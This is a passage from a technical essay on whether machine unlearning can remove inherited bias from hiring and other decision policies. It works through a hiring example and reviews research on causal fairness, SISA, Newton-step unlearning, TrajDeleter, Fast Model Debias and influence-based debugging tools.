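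*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) treats race as a higher-level description of other traits, much as red is of crimson and scarlet. If a bird pecks at a crimson object because it has learned to peck at red things, both the shade and the redness explain the peck, and nobody expects to change one without the other. On this account, changing race means changing some of the traits that make it up, and the modeler must state which ones.

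That choice can determine the result. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates. He found no preference when the candidates' other traits were identical, and a clear preference when those traits varied with ethnicity as they typically do. Leavitt argues that both are genuine causal effects, relevant to different questions.

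Hu and Kohler-Hausmann later argue, in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, that tests for discrimination are possible but depend on a theory of what race is and of what treatment is fair. The two sides now look fairly close. An employer can use counterfactual fairness if it first decides questions it cannot answer from the historical record, such as whether a degree from a historically Black college is part of an applicant's race, an effect of it or a separate qualification.

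### What causal fairness costs

Even when people agree on a causal model, a fairness rule based on it may have unwelcome results. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants to a college that valued both graduates and diversity. One group had fewer educational opportunities and so lower test scores on average. For every causal fairness rule they tried, some other policy with the same number of places produced more graduates and admitted more people from the disadvantaged group. Such a rule is strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that everyone who values both graduates and diversity would choose the alternative. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, most of these rules, including counterfactual fairness, are strongly Pareto dominated for almost every possible population of applicants.

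In their simulation, counterfactual fairness forced the college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their scores. The same thing happens in the variant of the worked example. Suppose that B's 300 qualified applicants would also have been qualified as members of A, and so would 200 of the other 700. Conversely, 200 of A's 500 qualified applicants would have gone untrained as members of B. Counterfactual fairness then requires the following:

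- A qualified person from B would have been qualified in A, so the employer must hire qualified people from both groups at the same rate, h.
- A qualified person from A had a 60% chance of being qualified in B and a 40% chance of not being. The average of B's two hiring rates, weighted this way, must also equal h, so the employer must hire B's unqualified applicants at rate h.
- An unqualified person from B might have been qualified or unqualified in A. By the same reasoning, the employer must hire A's unqualified applicants at rate h too.

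The employer has to hold a lottery.

The proof has exceptions. If belonging to B lowered every applicant's test score by exactly ten points, a college could use a cutoff ten points lower for B and be counterfactually fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such exact effects are rare, which seems right for something as complicated as schooling.

Silva, responding to other critics, says that counterfactual fairness should govern predictions, not final decisions. A college could predict each applicant's success in a counterfactually fair way and then add other aims, such as a minimum intake from some group. This helps when the inputs reveal a lot about what a person would have been like in another group. It does not help the employer in the example, because a prediction that uses only group and qualification is subject to the same arithmetic as a decision.

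Another reply, made in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023), is that the goal a policy pursues may itself be unfair, in which case it matters less that a fairness rule interferes with it. Nilforoshan and colleagues assume that decision-makers want graduates and diversity. Someone who thinks a college should give no weight to the effects of past injustice, even if this produces fewer graduates, does not have those preferences. Silva adds that institutions could share the cost of failure, for instance through public funds that reduce the stakes for borrowers who face prejudice.

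An employer could also correct some routes from group to decision and leave others alone, an approach called path-specific fairness. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) gives a way to calculate how much usefulness is lost by closing each route, and finds on several real datasets that fairness and usefulness are almost always in tension. Nilforoshan and colleagues' theorem also covers path-specific rules. Their result is a good reason to check what counterfactual fairness does before imposing it on final decisions. It does not show that the bias survives, because a policy can be free of inherited bias and still make poor decisions, as a lottery would if used to hire surgeons.

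### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Researchers designed unlearning to meet the retraining standard, but people often hope that it will meet one of the others. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes removal, which takes the influence of chosen training data out of a model, from suppression, which makes a model less likely to produce certain outputs. Neither guarantees the other. The paper's example is CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training pictures all had Creative Commons licences. The training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but the model can still draw something very like him because the data included people's own photographs of the character. Conversely, a filter that blocks pictures of Mickey Mouse does not remove what the model learned about him.

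They also argue that removal works only on discrete pieces of data. It cannot target a pattern a model has learned from many of them, such as the general idea of Spiderman, because there is no clear boundary around what to delete. Deleting only the copyrighted pictures would leave pictures of people dressed as Spiderman for Halloween, while deleting everything to do with spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would remove far too much.

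Cooper and colleagues write about generative models, which produce output such as text and images, but their point about patterns also applies to the hiring example. The discrimination is a difference between two rates, 80% and 50%, and no single record contains it. If recruiters had applied A's standard to B, they would still have rejected 100 of B's 500 qualified applicants. They actually rejected 250, and the files don't show which 150 of those rejections were due to prejudice.

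The point is weaker for a very simple policy. The example policy consists of four hiring rates, each of which depends in a known way on the records of one kind of applicant. An employer can therefore work out how a deletion would change a rate without knowing which individuals the recruiters wronged. This becomes much harder with more inputs. Amazon's hiring models recognised some 50,000 terms, and a bias spread across that many inputs is much more like the Spiderman example.

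Suppression, however, is easier for a decision policy. Nobody can check everything an image generator might draw, but a hiring policy has only two outputs. If the employer knows the applicants' groups, it can count the decisions for each group and adjust the cutoffs until the rates match, which achieves demographic parity without unlearning. The policy may still contain information about the group, and how much that matters depends on the complaint. A person whose private photographs helped train a model may object to their use even if the model never reproduces them. A rejected applicant mostly has reason to care about the decision, at least until the employer reuses the model for something else.

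Two other warnings from Cooper and colleagues apply to decision policies with little change. First, users of a generative model can reintroduce information that unlearning removed by including it in a prompt. An applicant's postcode can likewise supply information about race to a policy that no longer stores any. Second, a model's outputs differ from what people do with them. Cooper and colleagues note that researchers on algorithmic fairness had already made this point about risk scores, which a magistrate may weigh in different ways when deciding on bail.

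### The argument for unlearning

To show that unlearning can remove inherited bias, its supporters have to get from the retraining standard to something that the people affected would recognise as fair. The argument needs four premises:

1. The bias entered through records that the employer can identify.
2. A policy trained without those records would be free of the bias.
3. Unlearning produces a close copy of that policy.
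4. The result stays free of the bias in use.

Whether premise 2 is true depends on what "free of the bias" means, since the same retrained policy could pass the parity standard and fail the fair-history one. Premise 1 is doubtful in the variant with reformed recruiters, because their files contain no discriminatory decisions to find. Only premise 3 is about unlearning as a technique. An employer that deleted the records and trained a new policy from scratch wouldn't need premise 3, but would still need the others.

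## How unlearning works on a policy

Premise 3 is that unlearning produces a close copy of the retrained policy. With 2,000 applicants and four hiring rates, retraining takes only a moment, so an employer that can retrain doesn't need unlearning. Unlearning is more useful when training takes a lot of computation or when deletion requests keep arriving, as they can under privacy laws that let people withdraw their data.

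Exact unlearning redoes enough of the training that the deleted records have no effect on the resulting policy. Approximate unlearning adjusts the trained policy directly to try to bring it close to the one that retraining without those records would produce. Some approximate methods come with a proof of how close the two policies are, but many do not.

### Training in shards

SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated") is an exact method that reduces the retraining needed to delete a record by limiting which parts of training each record affects. As Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) explain in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, it splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, adding the shard's records one slice at a time and saving the model after each slice. The models then vote on new cases. To delete a record, SISA goes back to the version of that shard's model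 saved just before the record's slice was added and retrains from there.

If the employer splits its 2,000 records into ten shards of five slices each, it can delete one record from the third slice of a shard by repeating three of that shard's five training stages, without retraining the other nine models. But if it wants to remove 150 records scattered through the files, it avoids very little retraining. Each shard will hold about 15 of them, and the chance that at least one is in the first slice is roughly 96%, so nearly every model has to start again. SISA can group the records most likely to be deleted, but only if the employer suspects them before it trains the policy.

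The result is exactly what sharded retraining would produce, but ten small models that vote may still decide differently from one model trained on all the data.

### The Newton step

The best-understood approximate method makes a single correction to the trained model. Training chooses the model's settings, θ, to minimize the total loss, which adds up a penalty for each record that the model predicts badly. At the minimum, the slopes of all these penalties cancel out. Once the forget set is gone, the remaining slopes no longer cancel, and the imbalance is equal in size to g, the summed slopes of the deleted records. The Newton step corrects for it:

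θ_new = θ + H⁻¹g

Here H is the curvature of the loss on the remaining records. The settings change more when the loss on the deleted records has a larger gradient, and less when this curvature is high.

Suppose the employer deletes 150 of the 250 rejections of qualified applicants from B. Retraining would raise the hiring rate for these applicants from 250/500, or 50%, to 250/350, or 71%. (Premise 2 covers whether 71% is fair.) Let the penalty be the squared difference between the estimated rate and each decision, with 1 for hired and 0 for rejected. Each deleted rejection then has a slope of 1, so g is 150, and H is 2 × 350 = 700. The Newton step gives 0.5 + 150/700 = 71%, exactly the rate from retraining.

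The Newton step is not always exact. Logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions, uses a loss whose curvature changes as the model's settings change. With that loss, the same deletion gives a hiring rate of 70%. The step works well for a handful of records but less well for a large share of a group's records. If the employer deletes all 250 rejections, which are half of the group's records, retraining gives a hiring rate of 100%, but the Newton step gives only 88%.

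Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, set out the usual guarantee for such methods. For every set S of possible models,

P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in S) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are small, an observer can hardly tell which model came from unlearning. The proof needs a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl and has a single lowest point. In a bowl, a nearly flat spot must be close to the bottom, so if little slope is left after the Newton step, the retrained model must be nearby. Random noise added during training hides the remaining difference.

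A neural network's loss generally isn't bowl-shaped. It can have many low points, and a flat spot may be far from where retraining would have ended. Oesterling and colleagues mention that one way around this is to train most of the network with a privacy-protecting procedure and apply the Newton step only to a final linear layer.

Even with a convex loss, biased records are a hard case. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, study squared loss when the person doing the unlearning has the forget set but only a sample of the remaining records. With high probability, the distance between their unlearned model and the retrained one is at most a constant times

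ω × d × √(p/n)

where ω is the share of records deleted, p is the number of settings and n is the size of the sample. The term d measures how much a model trained only on the deleted records would differ from one trained only on the rest. Xie and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method with the same information can avoid an error of this order. An employer removing bias will tend to have a large d, because it picks out records that follow a different pattern from the others.

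A company correcting bias has one advantage over a company protecting privacy. Xie and colleagues point out that it only needs a model close to the retrained one, even if an observer can still detect traces of the deleted data. They use "bias" to mean any distortion from unrepresentative records.

### Methods without a guarantee

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, changing the settings so that the model predicts the forget set worse. In the example, it would raise the hiring rate for qualified people from B, which makes the 150 deleted rejections less likely. The rate would rise past the retrained policy's 71% towards 100%, because nothing in the forget set indicates where to stop. Xie and colleagues note that gradient ascent lacks convergence guarantees under typical conditions and can make the model less useful overall.

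AmnesiacML, the other method that Zhang and colleagues examine, keeps a log of how each batch of records changed the settings during training. To delete a record, the method subtracts the changes made by every batch that contained that record. This does not fully undo the record's influence, because later batches started from settings that the record had already altered.

Teacher-student methods train the model to copy a reference model's outputs. The retrained policy would be the ideal teacher, but having it would make unlearning unnecessary. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) instead uses the original model's outputs on held-out cases. The student learns to treat the forget set as the teacher treats these unfamiliar cases. This may disguise which records the model was trained on, but it looks much less useful against discrimination, because the original hiring policy would also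 favour A among applicants who were not in its training data.

### Policies that make a series of decisions

Hiring someone is a single decision, but a hospital may adjust a patient's treatment every few hours, and each choice affects the next. Policies for such problems often use a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. The program learns these values by working backwards:

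Q(s, a) = r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and deleting a record lowers the estimated value of a patient's last treatment by 10 points. The estimate for the treatment before it falls by 9 points, and the one before that by 8.1. At any of these stages a different treatment may now look best, so the effect of one record can be hard to trace.

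Gong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TrajDeleter*, proposed a method for deleting whole trajectories, each of which records one series of situations, actions and rewards. The first phase adjusts the policy to maximize

(average Q in the remaining situations) − λ × (average Q in the forgotten situations)

where λ sets the weight on forgetting. In other words, it trains the policy to do well in the remaining situations and badly in the forgotten ones. The second phase pulls the values for the remaining records back towards those of the original policy. Gong and colleagues tested the method on three simulated walking robots with six training algorithms. It took about three minutes, compared with more than three hours for retraining.

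The TrajDeleter paper reports that its method removed 94.8% of the targeted trajectories on average. That figure matches the paper's results when the forget set was 1% of the data, and including the tests with 5% lowers the average to 94.2%. A trajectory counts as removed when the paper's own auditing tool no longer identifies it as training data. The tool gives extra training to several copies of the original policy, then checks whether the unlearned policy's values along the trajectory are unusually far from the copies' values.

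This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the tool also failed to recognise about a fifth of the trajectories that nobody had tried to delete. And TrajDeleter directly lowers the values that the tool examines, so passing the test shows that those values have changed, but not that they match what retraining would produce.

A policy retrained without the deleted trajectories may still perform well in the situations they covered. Gong and colleagues treat poor performance in those situations as a sign of forgetting, because they reason that a policy performs well in situations it knows. But in their experiments, the deleted and remaining trajectories came from the same source, so a retrained policy would have seen many similar situations and would probably handle the forgotten ones about as well as before.

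In a hospital, TrajDeleter could hurt the people whom the deletion was meant to help. Suppose the hospital deletes the records of group B patients whom its doctors undertreated. A retrained policy would learn from the remaining patients, who received better care. TrajDeleter's first phase would instead train the policy to choose worse treatments for anyone in the same condition as the undertreated patients.

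TrajDeleter was good at repairing deliberate damage. Gong and colleagues corrupted the recorded actions in up to 5% of trajectories, which cut the policy's average reward by 37%, 7% and 19% on the three tasks. After unlearning, the average reward was within 2% of what a policy trained on clean data earned. This is encouraging for an employer that can identify its bad records, although a policy can have a good average reward and still make poor decisions in a few situations.

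Earlier work on unlearning whole environments has the same difficulty. In *Reinforcement Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023) define forgetting an environment as performing worse in it, and acknowledge that the result may not match retraining without that environment. They test success by checking whether an observer can still infer the environment's features from the policy's behaviour. If a bank used this approach to remove the influence of one prejudiced branch, it would get a policy that makes bad lending decisions at that branch.

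*Safe-RULE* (Jiang, Zhu and Kong, 2026) adapts the idea to policies that must keep cost, a measure of unsafe behaviour, below a limit. It assumes that someone has already identified the malicious records. In the situations those records cover, its method steers the policy towards actions that it rates as unsafe. In many of the simulations, the repaired policies had lower costs or higher rewards than the corrupted ones, but sometimes one improved while the other got worse. In one case, cost fell from 74 to 10, but reward also fell, from 2,898 to 1,801.

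In *Selective Amnesia*, Yang, Li and Wang (2026) stay closer to the retraining standard but remove an input instead of a record. Their method finds each point where the unwanted input changed, replaces the value there with the one the policy would have used if the input had stayed at its default, and carries the correction back through the earlier decisions. They then count how often the corrected policy chooses the same action as a policy trained without the input. Agreement was 100% on two very small tasks and averaged 86% on CliffWalking, a grid world where the agent must reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. An employer could use something similar to remove an applicant's sex from a sequential policy, but proxies for sex would remain.

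### Comparing unlearned and retrained policies

Many unlearning studies rely on a membership test, which uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a given record was in its training data. In *TOUR*, a benchmark for deleting trajectories, Pan, Ren and colleagues (2026) warn that a low membership score is ambiguous: the trajectory's influence may be gone, a different test might still detect it, or the unlearning may have damaged the policy so badly that it no longer does anything well.

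TOUR uses several membership tests, checks how well the policy still performs, and compares it with retrained policies. Pan and colleagues find that a single score can overstate how much a method has deleted, and that results vary by environment. TrajDeleter was a useful comparison but did not consistently outperform simpler methods.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test premise 3 most directly in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*. They trained a robot arm to place a cup by imitating 130 human demonstrations, 30 of which taught it to release the cup in the wrong place. They then tried to make the policy unlearn those 30 and compared the results with policies retrained on the other 100.

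| Policy | Successful placements out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Trained on all 130 demonstrations | 5 |
| Gradient ascent on the 30 bad ones | 7 |
| Further training on the 100 good ones | 9 |
| Redirected towards correct actions | 18 |
| Retrained on the 100 good ones | 20 |

A membership test could identify the deleted demonstrations perfectly both before and after the edit, even though the redirected policy looks like a success. At the stage of the task where the bad demonstrations went wrong, the edit closed only a quarter of the gap between the original policy's actions and a retrained policy's. With enough gradient ascent, the test did no better than it did on retrained policies, but the robot's actions were further from a retrained policy's than before the unlearning began. When Li and colleagues repeated this from two other starting policies, the test could still detect the deleted demonstrations.

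Retraining never gives exactly the same policy twice, so Li and colleagues trained 19 copies without the bad demonstrations to see how much they varied. On a combined measure of behaviour and detectability, where higher scores mean more unusual policies, the copies scored between 0.4 and 3.3. The unlearned policies of the same type scored between 16 and 57. The test rejected all of them as matches for the retrained copies at p = 0.05, the lowest value possible with 19 copies.

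Premise 3 therefore looks false for this kind of policy. An employer might not mind, because rejected applicants care about decisions, and the redirected robot mostly made the right ones. But the robot did so because the researchers supplied correct actions from the good demonstrations. To copy this approach, the employer would need examples of the right decisions for the people its recruiters treated unfairly, and if it had those, it could just train on them.

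The tests in these studies of sequential policies measure reward, cost, task success, similarity to a retrained policy, or how easily an observer can detect the deleted data. None of them compares groups of people, so a policy could pass them all and still treat group B as badly as before.

### When deletion changes fairness

Research on simpler policies does measure group gaps, and it shows that ordinary deletion can change them. If half of the 250 qualified people hired from B ask the employer to delete their records, 125 hires remain among 375 qualified applicants from B, and the hiring rate that the policy learns for B falls from 50% to 33%. Perfect unlearning would therefore widen the policy's gap with A from 30 points to 47, even though nobody made a new discriminatory decision.

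Zhang and colleagues compared SISA, AmnesiacML and full retraining on three standard datasets about income, bank customers and criminal reoffending. Deleting records evenly hardly affected fairness. When deletions were uneven, SISA produced fairer results than the other two methods.

SISA worked less well for Oesterling and colleagues, giving highly variable results and sometimes a larger racial gap than retraining. They also found that deleting records from the racial minority in the income dataset could narrow the gap, perhaps because some of those records were outliers. The two studies used different models, and on the income data Zhang and colleagues compared men and women instead of racial groups, so the conflict isn't very surprising. The effect probably depends as much on whose records are deleted as on the method. Oesterling and colleagues worry about a feedback loop, in which deletions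 make a model worse for one group and lead more of its members to withdraw their data.

### Keeping a policy fair during deletion

Oesterling and colleagues designed a method to prevent this. They start from a policy trained to satisfy equalized odds, which extends equal opportunity by also requiring equal rates of favourable decisions among the unqualified. The training loss has two parts:

prediction loss + γ × [ (1/(n_A n_B)) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yᵢ = yⱼ)(scoreᵢ − scoreⱼ) ]²

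Here, i runs over the n_A people in group A, j runs over the n_B people in group B, and γ now sets the weight on fairness. The term 1(yᵢ = yⱼ) equals 1 when persons i and j have the same label and 0 otherwise. The second part of the formula therefore penalizes the policy when people with the same label get systematically different scores in the two groups.

The ordinary Newton step does not work with this penalty because it requires each record to add its own separate term to the loss. The penalty compares each person with everyone in the other group who has the same label. In the worked example, if the label is qualification, deleting one qualified applicant from A removes 500 comparisons. Oesterling and colleagues rewrite the squared sum as a single sum over sets of four people, so they can work out exactly which terms a deletion changes. They then take a Newton step on the full loss.

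The unlearned policy's gap in equalized odds is provably at most the retrained policy's gap plus an amount that shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. The method was also tested with logistic regression on data about reoffending, income and high school students, with up to 20% of the records deleted. It ran 2 to 20 times faster than retraining and closely matched the fairness of a policy retrained with the same penalty. Results became erratic when the deleted records made up 10% of the income data and all came from the racial minority, but this removed nearly everyone in that group.

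The fairness comes from the penalty, which is in place before any deletion. If γ is zero, the method reduces to the ordinary Newton step and reproduces whatever gap retraining would leave. In the experiments, the researchers deleted records at random, either from the whole dataset or from one racial group, and did not choose them for their effect on bias. The method is therefore useful to an employer that already has a fair policy and must honour deletion requests, but not to one trying to make an unfair policy fair.

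Any fairness that unlearning preserves depends on the label. If the label is the recruiters' decision, a policy that reproduces all their decisions satisfies equalized odds, because in both groups it hires everyone the recruiters hired and nobody they rejected. The employer could delete records for years and still have a policy that treats qualified people from group B exactly as the recruiters did.

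## Deleting the records that carry the bias

An employer that wants to use unlearning against bias has to choose the forget set for its effect on the policy. This approach assumes that the employer can identify the right records (premise 1) and that a policy trained without them would be free of the bias (premise 2). Premise 2 is easier to start with, because the worked example shows what would happen if the employer could find all the right records.

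### Deleting every unfair rejection

By A's standard, the recruiters should have hired 400 qualified people from B instead of 250, and 100 unqualified people instead of 50. B therefore has 200 excess rejections, 150 of qualified people and 50 of unqualified ones. Suppose an informant identifies those 200 records for the employer. The employer can delete them and retrain, or keep them and change each "rejected" to "hired".

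| Hiring rate for B | Original policy | 200 records deleted | 200 records relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 250/500 = 50% | 250/350 = 71.4% | 400/500 = 80% |
| Unqualified | 50/500 = 10% | 50/450 = 11.1% | 100/500 = 20% |
| All (half of them qualified) | 30% | 41.3% | 50% |

The policy hires 50% of A, so relabelling closes the gap, while deletion closes only a little over half of it. The middle column shows the result of perfect retraining, so better unlearning would not close the rest. An applicant whom the recruiters wrongly rejected should count as a hire, but deleting her record only removes a rejection. Fair recruiters would have hired 400 of B's 500 qualified applicants and rejected 100. After deletion, the records contain 250 hires and the same 100 rejections.

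More generally, let t be the fair hiring rate for some kind of applicant and c the share of their records that are wrongful rejections. The recorded rate is t − c. Deleting the wrongful rejections raises it to (t − c)/(1 − c), which falls short of t by

c(1 − t)/(1 − c)

For B's qualified applicants c is 0.3 and the shortfall is 8.6 points. It shrinks to almost nothing when c is small.

To reach A's rates, the employer would have to delete about 188 rejections of qualified people and 250 of unqualified people, or 438 records instead of 200. But fair recruiters would also have made 238 of those rejections, so the employer would be adjusting the data to get a result it had chosen in advance, rather than removing the influence of discriminatory decisions. The deletions would also distort anything else the employer learned from the files. For example, 56% of the remaining applicants from B would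 be qualified, when the true share is 50%.

A Newton step can relabel records as well as delete them. For each record, it adds the slope of the loss with the old label and subtracts the slope with the new one:

θ_new = θ + H⁻¹ Σ (slope with old label − slope with new label)

With squared loss, each of the 150 relabelled records of qualified people contributes 1 − (−1) = 2, and H is 2 × 500 = 1,000. The hiring rate therefore rises by 300/1,000, from 50% to exactly 80%. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) suggests both kinds of update for mislabelled data, but its relabelling formula swaps the two slopes, so an employer that applied it as printed would cut the hiring rate to 20%.

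### Fast Model Debias

No real employer has such an informant. The best-known attempt to work without one is Fast Model Debias, a three-step method introduced in *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023).

The first step measures the bias. The method takes a set of cases from outside the training data, flips the protected attribute in each one, leaves every other input alone and records how much the model's output changes. If f is the model's predicted probability, xᵢ the other inputs of person i, aᵢ the person's group and āᵢ the other group, then the bias is

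B = average of | f(xᵢ, aᵢ) − f(xᵢ, āᵢ) |

In the worked example, changing an applicant's group shifts the chance of being hired by 30 percentage points for a qualified applicant and 10 for an unqualified one, so B is 0.20. Chen and colleagues present this as a test of counterfactual fairness, but it is narrower than the version Kusner and colleagues proposed, which also changes anything about the applicant that the group affects.

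The second step gives each training record k a score, using an influence function:

score = −(slope of B) × H⁻¹ × (slope of the loss on record k)

The rightmost term shows how strongly the record pulls on the model's settings. H⁻¹ converts that pull into a shift in the settings, and the slope of B converts that shift into a change in bias. The score is therefore the effect on bias of giving the record slightly more weight. Chen and colleagues call a record harmful if its score is positive, meaning that the record adds to the bias.

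The third step ranks the records, selects the most harmful and removes them with a Newton step.

The policy in the worked example is simple enough to check which records this procedure would choose. Deleting one record moves one hiring rate towards the other group's rate by the following amounts:

| Record deleted | Number of such records | Change in that hiring rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified person hired from A | 100 | 0.16 points |
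| Qualified person rejected from B | 250 | 0.10 points |
| Qualified person hired from A | 400 | 0.04 points |
| Unqualified person rejected from B | 450 | 0.02 points |

The most harmful records are those of unqualified people hired from A, because such hires are unusual and an unusual record has more effect on a rate. Deleting the 200 most harmful records would remove all 100 of these hires and 100 rejections of qualified people from B. The new policy would hire 40% of A and 36% of B, a smaller gap than the employer got by deleting the 200 excess rejections. But it would hire 80% of qualified people from A and only 62.5% of those from B. The scores identify the records that most affect the chosen measure, which are not necessarily the records of discriminatory decisions.

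### Three versions of the method

Chen and colleagues also changed the third step. In a second version, the Newton step replaces each harmful record with a counterpart that goes against the bias. A third version uses no training records. It takes the outside cases from the first step and adjusts the model as if removing each original from the training data and adding its flipped copy. This version is useful to a company that no longer has its training data.

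They compared the versions on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured so that the colour usually indicates the digit.

| Version | Accuracy | Bias | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.17% | 0.3735 | |
| Delete harmful records | 90.68% | 0.1182 | 36.87 s |
| Replace harmful records | 91.18% | 0.1023 | 39.63 s |
| Outside pairs only | 90.42% | 0.1051 | 0.059 s |

Deletion removed about two-thirds of the measured bias here, and the model became much more accurate. But every picture is labeled with the correct digit, so the model still learns from correct labels after the deletion, whereas an employer can't assume that its recruiters' decisions were all correct.

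The third version did about as well and was more than 600 times faster than deletion. It never deletes a training record and doesn't need to know where the bias came from. Chen and colleagues used it for their main results, including those on hiring-like data, so those results are not evidence for premise 1 or premise 2.

In the worked example, the third version would pull the two groups' hiring rates towards each other. With 1,000 representative pairs, the rates would meet at 65% for qualified applicants and 15% for unqualified ones. The blind policy has the same rates, and the employer could have got it by retraining without group as an input. With 2,000 pairs, the two groups would swap hiring rates.

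### Results on income data

In these experiments, the model closest to a hiring policy is a small neural network that predicts whether a person's income is above $50,000. It was trained on Adult, a widely used extract from the 1994 US census. Chen and colleagues used 500 outside cases and 2.5 seconds of computing to cut the bias for sex from 0.0195 to 0.0005, while accuracy fell from 85.40% to 81.89%. For race, bias fell from 0.0089 to 0.0013 and accuracy from 84.57% to 83.80%.

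The Fast Model Debias paper reports that its method was the best of those compared on both accuracy and bias. For sex, it had the lowest bias, but four other methods were more accurate. Its main advantage is speed. SenSeI, one of those four, reached a bias of 0.0016 with an accuracy of 83.91%, but took more than eleven minutes.

The starting bias was also very small. A value of 0.0195 means that flipping a person's recorded sex changed the predicted probability by about two percentage points on average. The difference between men and women in the data is much larger. *Example-based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning* (Surve and Pradhan, 2024) describes a version of Adult in which 31% of men and 11% of women have the higher income. A network that reproduced much of that difference must have got most of it from other inputs, such as occupation and marital status, which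 the flip does not change.

Another of Chen and colleagues' experiments on Adult supports this and shows how large a gap the flip test can miss. After they treated a logistic regression model, the flip test gave a bias of only 0.0019 for sex, but their measure of demographic parity, on which zero means equal treatment, was still 0.1438. For race, the two figures were 0.0006 and 0.4219. Other correction methods did worse on the parity measure.

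The 3.5-point fall in accuracy is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the test set, in which income is related to sex and race just as it is in the training set, so a model that stops using the relationship scores lower. The labels are also flawed. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, note that Adult records household income for married people, and that it contains more married men than married women. A model that better predicted each person's earnings might therefore score worse. The fall could be a real loss of accuracy, or part of it could come from the model no longer reproducing errors in the labels.

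### Which records are responsible?

Pradhan and colleagues had a different use in mind for influence functions. Their system, Gopher, looks for groups of training records that fit a short description and whose removal would most reduce a gap in the model's decisions. A group's responsibility is

(gap before removal − gap after removal) / gap before removal

The aim is to give a developer a short list of places to look for errors. In data about 1,000 German bank customers, the model favoured older people, and the group at the top of the list was women aged 45 or over. They made up 5% of the records, and removing those records cut the gap between older and younger people by 55%.

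This is a sensible way to begin an investigation, but deleting the group without investigating would be a mistake. Pradhan and colleagues found that the records at the top of the list were mostly of older people labelled as good credit risks. Those labels may have been correct. If so, deleting the records narrows the gap by removing accurate evidence of how reliable older borrowers were.

Surve and Pradhan's system, FairDebugger, extends the idea to random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and are popular for the kind of tables that employers and banks keep. Influence functions need a loss with smooth slopes, which trees lack, so FairDebugger uses an exact unlearning method that stores statistics at each branch and rebuilds only the parts of a tree that a deletion affects.

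On the same German data, the forest was about 10 points more likely to rate older people as good risks. FairDebugger listed five groups of records, each between 5% and 12% of the data, and removing any one of them cut the gap by 90% to 98%. Three of the groups were skilled employees with modest savings, people with no current account and no known property, and women who rented their homes and were or had been married. A gap is a difference between two averages, and many unrelated changes to the data can shift it, so it makes little sense to say that each group carried over 90% of the bias. The dataset is also small, and Surve and Pradhan report that the estimates for groups of this size can be off by up to 25%.

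Which records FairDebugger identifies for deletion also depends on the fairness measure. On the Adult dataset, it found that men with bachelor's degrees were the group most responsible for the gap in demographic parity, and removing their records cut the gap by 52%. When the measure was predictive parity, the group most responsible was women with bachelor's degrees, whose removal cut the gap by 2%.

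Gopher's results on Adult suggest why deletion helps so little there. Removing everyone who was married would have nearly eliminated the gap between men and women, but they make up about 47% of the data. If part of the problem is that the census extract measures the wrong income for married people, the error is in nearly half the records, and a model trained on the rest would have to make predictions about married people without having seen any.

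Pradhan and colleagues also tried changing the records' inputs and keeping their labels, instead of deleting the records. This sometimes worked better than deletion. On New York police stops, one edit cut the gap by 13.7%, while deleting the same records cut it by 8.2%. Editing worked less well on the German data, where the suggested edit changed women over 45 into men under 45. An employer that edited its own files this way would be training on records that don't describe real applicants.

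### How far to trust influence scores

Influence functions avoid retraining the model once for every record. Zhu and Cangelosi tested how accurate they are by training models on random halves of a training set and comparing the models' actual outputs with those the influence scores predicted. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the scores put the outputs in the right order, ranged from 0.50 on handwritten digits to 0.43 on photographs of food. Scores of this quality can help in choosing which records to inspect first, but they are a weak basis for deciding which ones to delete.

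The scores are likely to be less accurate for a large set of similar records, and biased historical data usually contains such a set. Deleting one rejection of a qualified person from B raises the hiring rate by 0.1 points. Adding up 150 such effects predicts a rise of 15 points, but deleting all 150 records raises the rate by 21.4, because each deletion makes the remaining records count for more. Pradhan and colleagues saw the same problem in practice. An estimate that also accounts for interactions between records fixed most of it in simple models, but greatly underestimated the effect of deleting groups of records from the training data of neural networks.

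*Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier findings that influence estimates in deep networks can be fragile, depend on the numerical method and approximate something other than the retrained model. Wu and colleagues also tested a technique that uses influence estimates to make small changes to training images, intended to make the model forget chosen records when it is trained further on them. It failed in all three runs of their main experiment. The public code had calculated changes for one version of each image and applied them to another, which they fixed before the test. Its changes to the labels were also too small for the computer's number format to register. They chose the records to delete at random and say that influence methods might do better in other settings, so the result doesn't show whether such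 methods can remove the effect of biased records, but it is a good reason to compare them with actual retraining.

### Retraining without the biased images

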